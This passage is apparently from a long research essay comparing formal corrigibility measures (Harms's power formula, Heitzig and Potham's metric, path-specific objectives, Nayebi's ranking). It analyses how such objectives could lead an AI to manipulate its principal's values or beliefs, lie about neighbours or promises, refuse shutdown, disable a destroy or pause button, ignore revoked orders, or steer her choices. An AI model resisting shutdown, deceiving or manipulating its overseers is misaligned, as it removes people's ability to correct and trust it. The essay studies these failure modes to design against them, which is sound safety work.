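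One reader of Turner's proposal argued that the guarantee is too strict. Suppose two goals look the same to the principal now, so she follows the same plan for both. The plan is perfect for the second goal but only 40% as good for the first. The AI knows another plan that is much better for the first goal and 99% as good for the second. If telling her about it would lead her to switch, a non-obstructive AI must not tell her, because the outcome for the second goal would be 1% worse. Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the reader agreed that this would handle the likely cases. The better plan would be permitted if the outcome for each goal could fall to 98% of what she would achieve without the AI.

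The reader also pointed out that the guarantee depends on how competently the principal is assumed to pursue each goal. If the AI assumes she never makes serious mistakes, it can satisfy the condition and still leave her in a situation where a single mistake would be disastrous. Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why corrigibility is valuable, not as a rule for an AI to optimize.

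An AI can be non-obstructive without being corrigible. An AI that hid itself, made up for the small amount of energy it used and otherwise left people alone would be non-obstructive even if nobody could correct it. So would one that helped people a great deal but refused all modification. Turner argues that this doesn't matter in principle, because people want corrigibility so that the AI doesn't get in their way. He still recommends building AIs that people can correct, since it would be hard to know in advance that a particular AI was non-obstructive for a wide set of goals. Non-obstruction is closer to corrigibility if the guarantee must still hold when the principal changes, as it does in Carey and Everitt's result about obedience and vigilance.

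### Learning the weights

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise between ignoring what the principal wants and relying on it. The AI would start with no knowledge of her goals and update a weight w_g for each one as evidence came in. Individual power would then become

I(s) = log₂ Σ w_g C_g(s)^ζ,

where the weights add up to 1. If they are all equal, this ranks situations exactly as the original formula does. If one goal has all the weight, the formula reduces to ζ log₂ C_g(s), and the AI simply tries to make that goal as attainable as possible. By changing how quickly the AI learns and forgets, a designer could choose any point between an AI that only empowers and an assistant that serves the goals it has inferred.

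Learning would solve the problem with the kitchen machine, because an AI that puts 95% of the weight on vegetarian dishes keeps the vegetarian menu. But learning also weakens the AI's reason to keep an off switch. Suppose the principal's only possible goals are "AI on" and "AI off", ζ is 2, and she presses the right button 95% of the time. With the switch in place, the sum is 0.95², or about 0.90, whatever the weights. If the AI removes the switch and stays on, the sum equals the weight on "AI on", so the AI removes the switch once it is more than about 90% sure that she wants it on.

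The confident robot in the off-switch game bypassed its human for much the same reason. Carey and Everitt note that an AI which learns its principal's values may also ignore instructions if it started with inaccurate beliefs. This is particularly serious because instructions are supposed to correct the AI's mistakes. If the AI initially assigns zero probability to the principal wanting something, Bayesian updating can never raise that probability, however often she asks for it.

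A designer could limit the damage by keeping part of the weight spread equally over all goals, regardless of the evidence. For the AI never to remove the switch in this example, that part must be at least 4% if the principal presses the wrong button 1% of the time, 19.5% if she does so 5% of the time, and 87.5% if she does so 25% of the time. The principals who make the most mistakes would therefore benefit least from an AI that learns.

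Learned weights can also bring back an incentive to influence what the principal wants. If the AI scores a future situation using the weights it will have by then, it would gain by giving her a lasting preference for things that are easy to provide, such as whatever is in stock. Under Harms's formula with working buttons, the AI gained instead by making her harder to predict.

A designer might instead let the AI learn the weights for ordinary matters and fix equal weights for goals about its own operation. The AI could then act on thirty years of vegetarianism without becoming less willing to be switched off. This requires separating ordinary matters from the correction of the AI, which is hard, as the example of the open refrigerator door showed. The AI could also still trade the switch away. If the principal presses the right button 95% of the time, the switch would always add 0.85 bits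 to her power, and the AI would give it up for anything that added more than that elsewhere.

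## Testing for manipulation

An AI can raise many of these scores by manipulating the principal instead of changing the world. It can manipulate her values, her beliefs or her choice of action, and anyone testing a formula should try all three. For each, the tester should compare the score when the AI leaves her alone with the score when it manipulates her. The formula fails if manipulation raises the score. It also fails if the score stays the same, because the AI would then manipulate her for the slightest advantage elsewhere. Finally, the tester should replace the manipulation with honest help that has the same result, and check whether the formula scores the two differently.

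Suppose the kitchen machine's tea and coffee buttons work perfectly, but the principal misremembers which is which and presses the wrong one 30% of the time. For Harms's formula, the drink she wants is worth 1 and the other 0. For Heitzig and Potham's metric, ζ is 2 and the two drinks are the only goals.

| What the AI does | Harms's power | Channel-capacity empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's metric |
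|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0.2 | 1 bit | −0.03 bits |
| Changes her tastes so that she prefers tea | 0.2 | 1 bit | −0.03 bits |
| Pressures her into pressing "tea" every time | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Teaches her which button is which | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reads her face and secretly nudges her hand to the right button | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Channel-capacity empowerment never changes, because it depends only on what she could press. The other two measures don't account for the change in her tastes, and they score the secret nudge as highly as the lesson. Heitzig and Potham's metric even rises slightly when the AI pressures her, for the same reason that it ranked a disconnected panel above an unreliable one.

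### Changing what the principal values

Harms's measure of power doesn't account for changes in the principal's actual values. He conceded that an AI whose only goal was to empower her would not be averse to brainwashing her, and would completely change her values if that increased her power in some other way. Suppose a drug stops Queen Alice from ordering the wrong food by mistake, but also changes her tastes. If her servants are perfect, the drug raises her average power from 42.7 to 50.2, so an AI that maximized her power would give it to her.

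His remedy was to multiply empowerment by a similarity factor:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the probability distribution of the principal's actual values if the AI follows its policy π, and P(V | π₀) is the distribution under the null policy. The similarity is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. One function Harms suggests is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. He chose a product because he didn't know how much empowerment should offset a given change in values, and a product is high only if both factors are.

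But a product still lets the AI trade similarity for empowerment. Suppose the drug raises the chance that Alice comes to love cake above all from 10% to 40%, and changes nothing else about her values. Then D = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) = 0.31, and the similarity is 0.73. Retraining the 70% servants alone gave an empowerment of 19.2. Retraining them and drugging Alice gives a product of 26.8 × 0.73 = 19.6, so the AI drugs her because 19.6 is higher.

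The product can also misrank harmful systems. Suppose two systems each reduce the principal's power by 10, and one of them also brainwashes her, which lowers the similarity to 0.2. Their scores are −10 and −2, so the brainwashing system looks better. An AI maximizing the score would avoid both by doing nothing, which scores 0, but an engineer using the formula to rank designs could be misled. Harms's separate measure of manipulation correctly rates the brainwashing system as worse. It adds 1 to the power the principal has lost, divides by the similarity and subtracts 1, which gives 10 for the first system and 54 for the second.

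Harms called the similarity factor crude and noted that it discourages the AI from helping people improve their values, even by discussing the history of philosophy. Suppose the principal asks for ethics lessons, and they raise the chance that she becomes a vegetarian from 10% to 40%. The similarity is 0.73, the same as if the AI had raised that chance by hypnotizing her. Harms added that the AI might even brainwash her afterwards to make her unlearn the lessons.

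A reader objected that the factor also prevents the AI from defending its principal against other manipulators, perhaps even when she asks it to. Suppose a cult recruiter would win her over with 90% probability if the AI did nothing, and the AI can cut this to 10%. Protecting her reduces the similarity to 0.17, so the AI loses most of its score. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI couldn't even let her use a general-purpose tool, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate her on behalf of people who would have influenced her if it had done nothing. For example, if the AI's spam filter had already blocked the recruiter's messages, the AI would have a reason to convert her itself.

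Harms had already noticed a related problem with long periods. A principal whose AI never did anything would presumably deactivate it and build another. If that second AI would have changed her values over the years, the actual AI has a reason to change them in the same way.

### A comparison limited to the present

Harms answered the reader by shortening the comparison. In the revised version, the AI hypothetically has a tiny chance each minute, say 1 in 10³⁰, of freezing for that minute, and otherwise acts normally. The baseline is then what the principal would value if the AI froze now. She wouldn't scrap an AI because it froze for a minute, so the calculation no longer involves an imaginary replacement. The AI can also build her a fortress when she orders one, because at each moment her values are about the same whether or not the AI freezes, even though the fortress may eventually change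 them a great deal.

This deals with most of the objection about other manipulators, but not with manipulation that works quickly. If someone sends the principal an image that would change her values within seconds, a frozen AI would let her see it, so blocking it moves her values away from the baseline. The AI is also penalized as much as before for a lesson that changes her mind within the minute.

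The shorter comparison can miss manipulation if the AI changes her values slowly. Suppose it raises the chance that she wants a garden from 50% to 90%. A single comparison between the beginning and the end gives a similarity of 0.69. If the AI spreads the change evenly over a thousand minutes, each minute's similarity is above 0.999999, and even the product of all thousand is above 0.999. Because the baseline shifts as her values change, these comparisons don't measure the total change. Harms suggested adding a smoothed penalty for manipulating the principal's past and future selves, but he didn't work it out.

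Another reader proposed that each instruction should authorize a certain amount of influence. If the principal asks the AI to teach her philosophy, it should influence her about as much as an ordinary way of carrying out that request would. It shouldn't choose its explanations to convert her, or try to keep her from changing her mind. Harms liked the idea but pointed out that a propagandist might pay AIs to give their principals certain values. An AI with permission to influence its principal could use that permission to promote the propagandist's values and keep the money. The influence therefore has to be ordinary in kind as well as in amount. The reader accepted this, but wondered whether the AI should sometimes pass such an offer on to the principal, since someone might be glad to take an insurance company's money to stop smoking.

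This is the most promising of the suggestions because it distinguishes a lesson she asked for from one she didn't. However, it needs a standard for what is ordinary. The obvious standard is how human teachers and advisers behave, but some of them manipulate people, and an AI may have methods that no human teacher has ever used.

A third suggestion was that the AI should do what its principal wants at each moment, which probably includes not manipulating her. Harms replied with a counterexample. On Monday he wants to become someone who, by Tuesday, wants to exercise, but he doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that acted on his wants might manipulate him into enthusiasm for exercise. He thinks a corrigible AI would follow his instructions and leave his motivation alone, even if his distrust were unjustified.

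### Steering what she does

Harms's formula yields zero power when an AI forces everyone to order pizza, and reduced power when it forces only some orders. Suppose the AI makes Alice order pizza with probability q, whatever she wants, and otherwise leaves her alone. The forced orders contribute equally to both terms of the formula and cancel, so her power is 1 − q times what it was. If the AI forces half her orders, her average power with perfect servants falls from 42.7 to about 21.4.

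The protection depends on the subtracted term, which also caused the formula's failure. The repair that drops this term lets the AI gain by steering the principal. In the garden and playground example, money was worth 0.9 whichever one the principal wanted, and following her unclear orders was worth 0.8. An AI that pressured her into asking for money would score 0.9 while appearing perfectly obedient.

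Even the original formula rewards steering that depends on what Alice wants, as the secret nudge shows. Mind-reading servants who ignore her orders and bring her favourite food give her no power. But if they use their mind-reading to make her say "pizza" when she wants pizza, the formula gives her full credit for the order. It can't distinguish the servants' interference from her own judgement because it measures only how strongly her actions depend on her values.

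An AI with this incentive would intervene whenever it thought the principal was about to make a mistake. If it considered an order to shut down a mistake, it would nudge her away from giving that order, even though the order is supposed to work whether or not the AI agrees with it. If the AI had misjudged what she wanted, it would still calculate that her power was rising.

### Changing what she believes

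False beliefs often reduce the power of the person who holds them. If the AI convinces the principal that the tea and coffee buttons are swapped, she presses the wrong one more often, and the values of both Harms's formula and Heitzig and Potham's metric fall. Cases where a false belief helps people get what they want are harder.

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to exploit some of these cases by misleading people about how others will behave. This is a hypothesis that they don't analyze formally. They mention coordination games and social dilemmas, where people acting on accurate expectations end up with a result that is bad for everyone.

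Suppose two neighbours share the job of watching a river gauge at night. One watcher is enough, so each is tempted to leave it to the other. With accurate beliefs about each other, each independently watches on half the nights, so nobody watches on a quarter of them. The AI then tells each neighbour that the other hardly ever watches. Each now watches on 90% of nights, still independently, so the gauge goes unwatched on only 1%. Fewer floods surprise them, and they can attain more of their goals, but each wrongly believes that the other watches on only 10% of nights.

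Heitzig and Potham defend this the same way they defend an AI's refusal to be paused. They also suggest penalizing the AI for any gap between what people believe about each other and its own model of how people behave. This would discourage the AI from lying about others and encourage it to share what it knows.

In the example, each neighbour's belief differs from the AI's model by 2.5 bits, or about 5 bits in total. If the AI subtracts the penalty from its measure of human power with a weight of 1, it lies only when lying raises that measure by more than about 5 bits. A more capable AI may find lies that raise it by more than that.

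The penalty also misses lies that lead people to correct beliefs about each other's behaviour. Suppose two villagers could repair a bridge together, but each will turn up only if she is confident that the other will. The AI tells each of them that the other has already promised to come. Both turn up, so each was right about what the other would do, and the divergence is 0. The AI lied about the promises, but the penalty covers only people's beliefs about behaviour. If the AI's model is wrong, the penalty also gives the AI a reason to persuade people to believe the same errors.

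Nayebi instead treats truthfulness as a separate goal, ranked below deferring to the principal and keeping the switch accessible, but above limiting side effects and doing the task. Because the ranking is strict, no gain on the task can justify a lie, but lies that serve the two higher goals are still allowed. An AI can also manipulate people without saying anything false. For example, it could tell the principal about every success of a project she is thinking of stopping, and mention its failures only if she asks.

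### Preferences the AI can influence

Manipulation is also a problem for AI systems that don't measure power. Harms points out that an AI trained to help its principal get what she wants might manipulate her into wanting something easy to provide, such as paperclips. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this incentive formally, building on earlier work that includes a 2022 paper by Carroll and others.

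Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. They add a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, which determines how she evaluates everything the AI does. They call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best under every value of θ that the AI could bring about.

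In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want the AI to show him any, even if he later becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would want the AI to show them to him all the time, even if he later stopped believing. The two versions of Bob disagree about every policy, so the situation is ambiguous.

Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's approval at each moment, as recommender systems do in effect when they maximize clicks. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores −100, because he still objects. After that he is a believer, and each later theory scores 100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI converts him.

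Using Bob's initial preferences throughout would prevent this, but if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the AI learns his preferences, the AI keeps showing them to him forever. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

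Harms's similarity factor can cause a similar lock-in. It protects whatever values the principal would have without the AI's influence, including values that someone else has already manipulated her into holding. If a cult has recruited her, the factor penalizes the AI as much for helping her leave as it would have for recruiting her.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that can influence preferences, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Every objective either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing. These results don't rule out a better objective, and Carroll and colleagues claim only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

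### Removing the incentive

An AI may not need to know which changes in a person are good if it never gains anything by changing her. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) take this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world *delicate* if designers can't easily say what they want it to be like and an AI acting deliberately could easily do harm there. A person's political beliefs are an example.

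The method changes how the AI evaluates its actions. Let Z be the delicate part of the world. For each action, the AI calculates the reward it would get if Z developed as it would have under a default action, while everything else responded to the action it is considering. In a causal diagram, this cuts every path from the AI's action through Z to its reward.

Suppose an AI chooses which news articles a woman sees, and its reward is how much she reads. Balanced articles earn 1.0 and leave her tastes unchanged. Outrage articles earn 0.8 from her current tastes and another 0.5 later, because they make her tastes narrower and easier to satisfy. An ordinary AI chooses outrage articles, because their total of 1.3 is higher than 1.0. An AI with a path-specific objective ignores the 0.5, because it depends on the change in her tastes, and chooses balanced articles, because 1.0 is higher than 0.8.

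But if outrage earned 1.1 from her current tastes, this AI would choose it, and her tastes would narrow as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their method removes the AI's reason to change her tastes but doesn't require it to keep them constant. It is therefore safe only if the delicate part of the world is also *stable*, meaning accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many directions and can think for themselves. How to prove stability is an open problem, and stability seems doubtful for someone who gets most of her news from the AI.

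The method handles philosophy lessons better than Harms's factor does, because the AI loses nothing if the principal changes her mind. The AI also loses nothing by protecting her from a cult recruiter when she asks. But it has no reason to protect her values unasked, because the calculation uses the values she would have if the AI had taken the default action.

To apply this to corrigibility, a designer would have to decide what belongs in Z. Including the principal's values seems sensible. Including her beliefs would remove the AI's incentive to deceive her, but also its incentive to inform her. For example, when the AI teaches her which button makes tea, her power rises only because her beliefs change. If her beliefs are in Z, the AI has no incentive to teach her this or to warn her that the off switch is broken.

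The calculation also requires a causal model. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments can't in general identify these effects, except those within a single step. A designer can observe that outrage earns 1.3 in total, but needs assumptions about how tastes change to separate the 0.8 from the 0.5.

### Persuasion and manipulation

None of these formulas can by itself distinguish legitimate persuasion from manipulation. The similarity factor penalizes both, the power measure alone ignores both, and a path-specific objective removes the AI's incentive to do either. Definitions from 2025 and 2026 draw the distinction in words rather than in a formula.

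The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with honest, rational argument that leads them to authentically endorse their new beliefs. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines it as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) emphasizes exploiting weaknesses in how people make judgements, for instance through emotional framing.

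To turn any of these tests into a formula, a designer would have to define understanding, endorsement or reasoning for a particular person. This becomes harder as the AI becomes more capable. A principal may never fully understand why a brilliant teacher's explanation convinced her, so a strict test of awareness would count such teaching as manipulation. A looser test might miss an argument that the AI designed to exploit her.

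*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, a 2025 research agenda, uses a criterion that looks easier to formalize. It counts influence as manipulative if it aims to be effective but isn't explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the other person. This covers true but misleading statements, and it concerns how the AI selects its messages, which a designer can control. A designer could score each message by how well it reveals the relevant reasons, and give the AI no reward for changing the principal's mind. But what counts as a reason depends partly on what the principal cares about. The risk of heart disease is a much stronger reason for her to change her diet if she values a long life. Scoring messages this way would therefore require at least a rough model of her values.

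Carroll and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt, which is that the same mathematics can also describe influence that may seem desirable. Suppose the AI gets Bob to take up running. He hates the idea at first but loves running once he has started, and each version of him would want the AI to follow that version's preference throughout. The numbers could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, so a formula that used only those numbers would have to classify both kinds of influence as acceptable or both as unacceptable, although most people would object only to the conspiracy theories. To distinguish them, the formula needs further information, such as how the AI changed Bob's mind or which of his preferences deserve more weight.

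That information need not amount to a complete theory of human values. Harms admits that his formula requires the AI to roughly understand its principal's values to avoid disturbing them, but he distinguishes this from requiring designers to specify good values in advance. The distinction is fair, but the AI would still need to know which changes count as disturbances. One reader imagined a sequence of pictures that would rewrite any viewer's preferences. An AI could regard a person who had seen them as damaged, or as someone who had always been disposed to want different things after seeing those pictures. The AI would behave the same way under either interpretation until it became able to make the pictures. Harms agreed that this was the murkiest part of his proposal.

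For now, Harms would rely on examples. He would choose a small set of familiar tasks, try to list every form manipulation could take in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else, relaxing this restriction gradually as experiments showed how the AI behaved. The reader who raised the problem of outside manipulators worried that these examples would mix several ideas of manipulation, and that chance would determine which one the AI learned.

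## Testing whether the principal can still commit and act

An AI can obstruct the principal's decisions without tampering with her mind. Choosing one option usually closes others, so a formula that rewards keeping options open may give the AI a reason to stop her from deciding anything.

Suppose the principal owns a plot of land and has eight designs for a house, only one of which can be built. Before she chooses, she can bring about any of eight outcomes, so her channel-capacity empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Once the house is built, only one outcome is left, so her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Without discounting, Heitzig and Potham's metric also falls from 3 bits to 0. Harms's measure of power falls from 0.875 to 0 if the principal's favourite design is worth 1 to her and the others are worth 0. All three measures fall to 0 even though she has exactly the house she wanted. Turner's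 policy-modification corrigibility stays the same, because the house doesn't affect the AI's policy.

None of these measures penalizes building the house if her power is measured when she chooses a design. An AI that will build whatever she orders gives her 3 bits, and one that refuses to build gives her 0. The conflict arises when a formula also counts her power on later days, for example by adding up the bits of goals she can attain on each of ten days. If the AI builds the house on the first day, she has 3 bits that day and none on the other nine, for a total of 3. If it ignores her until the tenth day and then builds what she orders, every design remains attainable on all ten days, so the total is 30. Ignoring her for nine days therefore scores 27 bits higher than building the house on the first day.

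### Averaging over time

Harms ran into this problem when he extended his formula from one decision to a series of them. He gave the principal separate values and a separate action at each time t, and allowed her values at any time to concern the whole course of events, past and future. He then took an average:

average corrigibility(π) = (1/T) Σ empowerment_t(π) × sim_t(π).

T is the number of points in time, empowerment_t is how much the AI's policy adds to the power of the principal as she is at time t, and sim_t is the similarity factor for her values at that time. Every version of her counts equally, including versions from long ago.

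As a result, the principal can't revoke her earlier orders. If turning everything into paperclips would best empower the first version of the principal, perhaps because she ordered it, Harms expects the AI to remain inclined to do so no matter how often she later says she has changed her mind. He wasn't sure whether this was desirable. The same behaviour would also prevent a principal with a brain tumour from undoing an earlier order to make the world good.

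A small example shows how earlier orders can override the latest one. On Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, the principal tells the AI whether to cut down her orchard. The AI can only cut it down on Wednesday night. Each day she is equally likely to want the orchard cut or kept, whatever she wanted before, and the outcome is worth 1 to that day's principal if it matches her wish and 0 otherwise. If the AI follows Wednesday's order, Wednesday's principal has a power of 0.5 and the other two have none, so the average is 0.17. If it follows the majority, each order decides the outcome half the time, so each day's principal has a power of 0.25 and the average is also 0.25. An AI that maximizes average power therefore follows the majority. If she tells it to cut down the orchard on Monday and Tuesday but calls it off on Wednesday, it still cuts the orchard down.

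Averaging the principal's power over time can also make the AI refuse to shut down. Suppose she orders it to shut down for good on the first of ten days, and obeying would give that day's principal a power of 0.5. On each of the other nine days she could give some ordinary order, also worth 0.5 if the AI is still there to carry it out. Shutting down gives an average of 0.05, and refusing gives 0.45. As when the AI refused to use up resources, this happens because the formula treats her later values as arbitrary. Even if the AI is certain that she will never want it back, it stays on because the formula still counts versions of her who might.

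### Giving the present more weight

Harms concluded that he had taken a wrong step, and suggested giving most of the weight to the present. The meaning of "the present" in such a formula is unclear, since a policy covers every situation rather than one particular time. He answered that a real machine has to infer the time from clocks, memories and other inputs. If its inputs on Monday and Tuesday are identical, it must behave the same way on both days. The AI therefore has a probability distribution over possible times, which Harms used in place of equal weights. The more certain the AI is of the time, the more it serves the principal as she is now.

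This deals with both examples. If the AI is 98% sure it is Wednesday, following Wednesday's order about the orchard scores at least 0.49, while following the majority still scores 0.25. In the shutdown example, the AI obeys as long as more than half the weight is on the first day.

But an AI that puts too much weight on the principal's present power can end up preventing her from correcting it later. Suppose she orders a garden or a playground on Monday, the work takes two days, and there is a 20% chance that she will give a fresh order on Tuesday, whatever she said on Monday. If the AI will listen on Tuesday, Monday's order decides the outcome 80% of the time, so her power is 0.4 on Monday and 0.5 on Tuesday. If the AI arranges on Monday not to hear from her again, her power is 0.5 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. An AI that counts only her power on Monday therefore cuts her off. It keeps listening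 only if at least a sixth of the weight is on Tuesday.

The weight on the present has to be between a half and five-sixths to handle both this example and the shutdown example, and those limits change with the numbers. A reader of Harms's essays asked about a similar case, in which the principal sets the AI a task and wants to be able to stop it halfway. Harms replied that his answer was becoming long and mathematical. He had earlier suggested spreading the weight a little over neighbouring times, and hoped this might lead the AI to check with its principal, though he called this wishful thinking.

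The principal also loses the ability to bind herself. Suppose she tells the AI on Sunday not to release her savings that week, whatever she says later. On Wednesday she asks for the money, and the AI hands it over because it now serves the principal as she is on Wednesday. She could instead ask it to rewrite itself so that Sunday's wishes take priority, but that raises the separate problem of self-modification. The formula also gives Wednesday's order the same weight whether she has changed her mind, been threatened or developed a brain tumour.

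The same reader wondered whether developers could train a competitive AI that had only short-term ultimate preferences. Harms's version is less limiting than that question suggests, because the principal on Sunday can care about next year. The AI will therefore make long-term plans for her, but it will drop them as soon as a later version of her tells it to.

### Asking for confirmation

An AI that obeys at once will also carry out orders that the principal gave by mistake or under pressure. The earlier example, in which the AI asks once and then obeys, comes from Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 8, which concerns how often an AI should check.

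Before the principal says anything, the AI picks a whole number k and binds itself to do A or B once she has ordered it and confirmed the order k − 1 times. At each step she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. If her answers disagree, they start again. Each step multiplies the value of the result by γ. Her capability for whichever goal she has is

C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq),

where p = (1 − ε)ᵏ is the chance that all her answers are right, and q = 1 − p − εᵏ is the chance that they disagree. The table gives the results for an error rate of 10% and a discount factor of 0.99.

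| Confirmations | Chance of the wrong result | Average number of steps | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

The first question removes almost nine percentage points of error and adds about 1.4 steps, each of which costs about 1%. The second removes only one more point and adds 1.7 steps, so it isn't worth asking. (The pair's 2025 paper said that the AI would ask twice with these numbers, but the later proof gives once.)

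A more patient AI asks more questions. With a discount factor of 0.999 it asks twice, and with 0.9 it doesn't ask at all. As the principal's error rate increases, the number of questions rises and then falls. With the discount factor back at 0.99, the AI doesn't ask if she errs 1% of the time, and it asks twice if she errs 20% of the time. If she errs 49% of the time, it again doesn't ask, because she is almost as likely to contradict a correct order as a mistaken one.

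The AI eventually obeys because a goal it never carries out doesn't count as attainable. If it asked for confirmation forever, the principal's capability for both A and B would be 0, the worst possible score. An AI that plans the whole exchange in advance therefore has a reason to stop asking and act.

This argument depends on the AI binding itself beforehand. Proposition 8 assumes that the AI cares only about the principal's present power. Suppose such an AI hasn't bound itself, and the principal has just ordered A and confirmed the order. Doing A leaves her with 0 bits of power, as finishing the house does. Starting the exchange again never leaves her with less, and leaves her with 0.89 bits if the AI would obey next time (counting only A and B as goals, with ζ = 2). So the AI has a reason to start again instead of doing A, and it will have the same reason next time. The separate theorem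 about commitments doesn't solve this, because in that theorem the AI binds itself to the policy it would have followed anyway. A designer who wants the obedience in Proposition 8 must also build in the commitment.

The model also treats the principal's errors as independent slips. But if she has misunderstood something, or someone is threatening her, she will probably give the same wrong answer every time. If all her errors were like this, asking her to confirm once would lower her capability from 0.891 to 0.882, so the AI should obey without asking.

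Waiting can help when asking again doesn't. Suppose 5% of the principal's orders come from someone who is coercing her but will soon leave. If the AI acts at once, it does what she wants 95% of the time. If it waits until she is free to speak, it always does what she wants, but each step of waiting reduces the value of the result by 1%. Waiting is better if it takes at most five steps, because 0.99⁵ is about 0.951. Heitzig and Potham point out that waiting also gives her longer to change her mind when the action is irreversible.

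A formula should therefore allow some delay. Proposition 8 suggests a kind in which the AI fixes the number of questions in advance and asks the same number whether the order is A or B. An AI that asked three times about orders it disagreed with and once about the rest would be steering its principal. Both A and B end the exchange for good, but a mistaken pause is usually easy to undo, so an AI told to pause should pause first and ask afterwards.

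### The pause button and the destroy button

The AI in Heitzig and Potham's model usually disables its destroy button but keeps its pause button, because destruction, unlike a pause, can't be undone. Their Proposition 10 gives the conditions for this.

The proposition assumes one principal and an AI that fully maximizes her long-term power. Apart from the buttons, she has y bits of power while the AI is running and x bits while it is paused or destroyed, with y larger than x. Each working button adds 1 bit. The AI expects her to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q. It can change the buttons only while it is running, and only if she hasn't just pressed one. It therefore never resists a press, but it may remove a button before she presses it.

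Suppose y is 100 and x is 90, so the AI's help is worth 10 bits. The pause button adds 1 bit at every step and removes 10 bits at each step when the AI is paused, so it is worth keeping if she pauses the AI less than about a tenth of the time. In Heitzig and Potham's simulation, which discounts later power by a factor of 0.99 per step, the limit is about 1 in 11. The destroy button also adds 1 bit, but pressing it takes away the AI's help and both buttons at every later step. With this discount, all later steps together count for about as much as 100 present ones. According to the paper's approximate formulas, the AI keeps the destroy button only if she has less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it at each step.

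These limits are probably too high. The proof uses the number of bits raised to a negative power, but the objective derived in the same paper uses 2 raised to a negative multiple of the number of bits. If that multiple is 1, the penalty doubles with every bit the principal loses. An AI whose help is worth 10 bits then disables even the pause button if it expects her to use it more than about once in 1,000 steps. If its help is worth only 3 bits, the limit is about once in 7 steps. The general conclusion still holds, but a very helpful AI would tolerate far less pausing than the simulation suggests.

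The limits also work against careful principals. Someone testing a new AI might pause it every fifth step to look at what it has done. In the simulation, the AI would disable the button if it expected these pauses, but would keep it for a principal who hardly ever used it.

A press also carries no information in this model. The probabilities p and q are fixed, and the AI's help is worth y − x bits whether or not she presses. Real principals are much more likely to destroy an AI when it has gone wrong, which is when its help may have negative value. An AI that treats her presses as random events has no reason to take one as evidence that she has noticed something it missed.

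The result depends on how much the AI cares about later power. If it counted only the principal's present power, it would keep both buttons, since each adds 1 bit now and the losses come later. Giving more weight to the present helps here, as it did with Harms's average, but it also removes protections that a principal might want. Heitzig and Potham expect that an AI that cares about people's future power will give someone the means to harm herself only if it thinks she most probably won't do so, whereas an AI that cared only about the present would hand over anything that gave her more options.

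A motorbike can harm its rider, so if the AI thought an accident likely enough, it would withhold the motorbike for the same reason that it disables the destroy button. Many people would welcome such caution about a weapon, but the AI should respect a principal's decision to ride a motorbike.

### Whether a narrower measure avoids the problem

Disabling the destroy button follows directly from preserving general power, so it isn't an error by Heitzig and Potham's standard. It is still a failure of corrigibility, even if the AI is right about how much it helps. Deciding to do without an AI permanently is an irreversible choice, like choosing a house, and the principal should be free to make it.

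*Consequentialism & corrigibility* argues more generally that preferences purely over future states may be fundamentally at odds with corrigibility, because being able to turn the AI off when we want to is not a fact about a future state. In Heitzig and Potham's metric, "AI destroyed" is one more state that the principal might want, and the AI's help with other goals can outweigh it. The essay proposes an AI that judges whole plans by how well they fit two ideas, producing many paperclips and humans remaining in control, and then combines the two judgments, perhaps as a weighted average. With a weighted average, enough paperclips can still make up for some loss of control.

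Measuring correction power removes part of the problem, because the AI's help no longer counts and so can't make up for losing a button. If the principal can leave the AI running, pause it or destroy it, and each counts as a different policy, she has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of correction power by Turner's measure. Disabling the destroy button lowers this to 1 bit, so a single measurement favours keeping both the pause and destroy buttons.

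If the principal's correction power is added up over time, an AI that maximizes the total would stop her from destroying it so that she could keep correcting it. A destroyed AI has no policy for her to change, so her correction power is 0 from then on. If she destroys the AI on the first of ten days, her total is 1.58 bits. If the AI disables the destroy button, she has 1 bit on each day, for a total of 10 bits.

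Carey and Everitt's obedience condition avoids this because the AI must meet it when the principal asks for shutdown, and can't make up for a refusal with better scores at other times. Nayebi's strict ranking avoids it too, because it puts both deference and access to the switch above the task, so no amount of help with the task can compensate for losing either. Deference has to rank above access to the switch, because if the order were reversed, the AI could refuse an order to destroy itself on the ground that the switch would no longer work.

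## Testing for resource acquisition

Suppose the principal asks her AI to pay the household bills, and it pays them but then, without being asked, trades shares until she is rich. She may be pleased, but an AI that takes control of money, land or energy on its own initiative becomes harder to correct, so a corrigibility formula shouldn't reward it for doing so.

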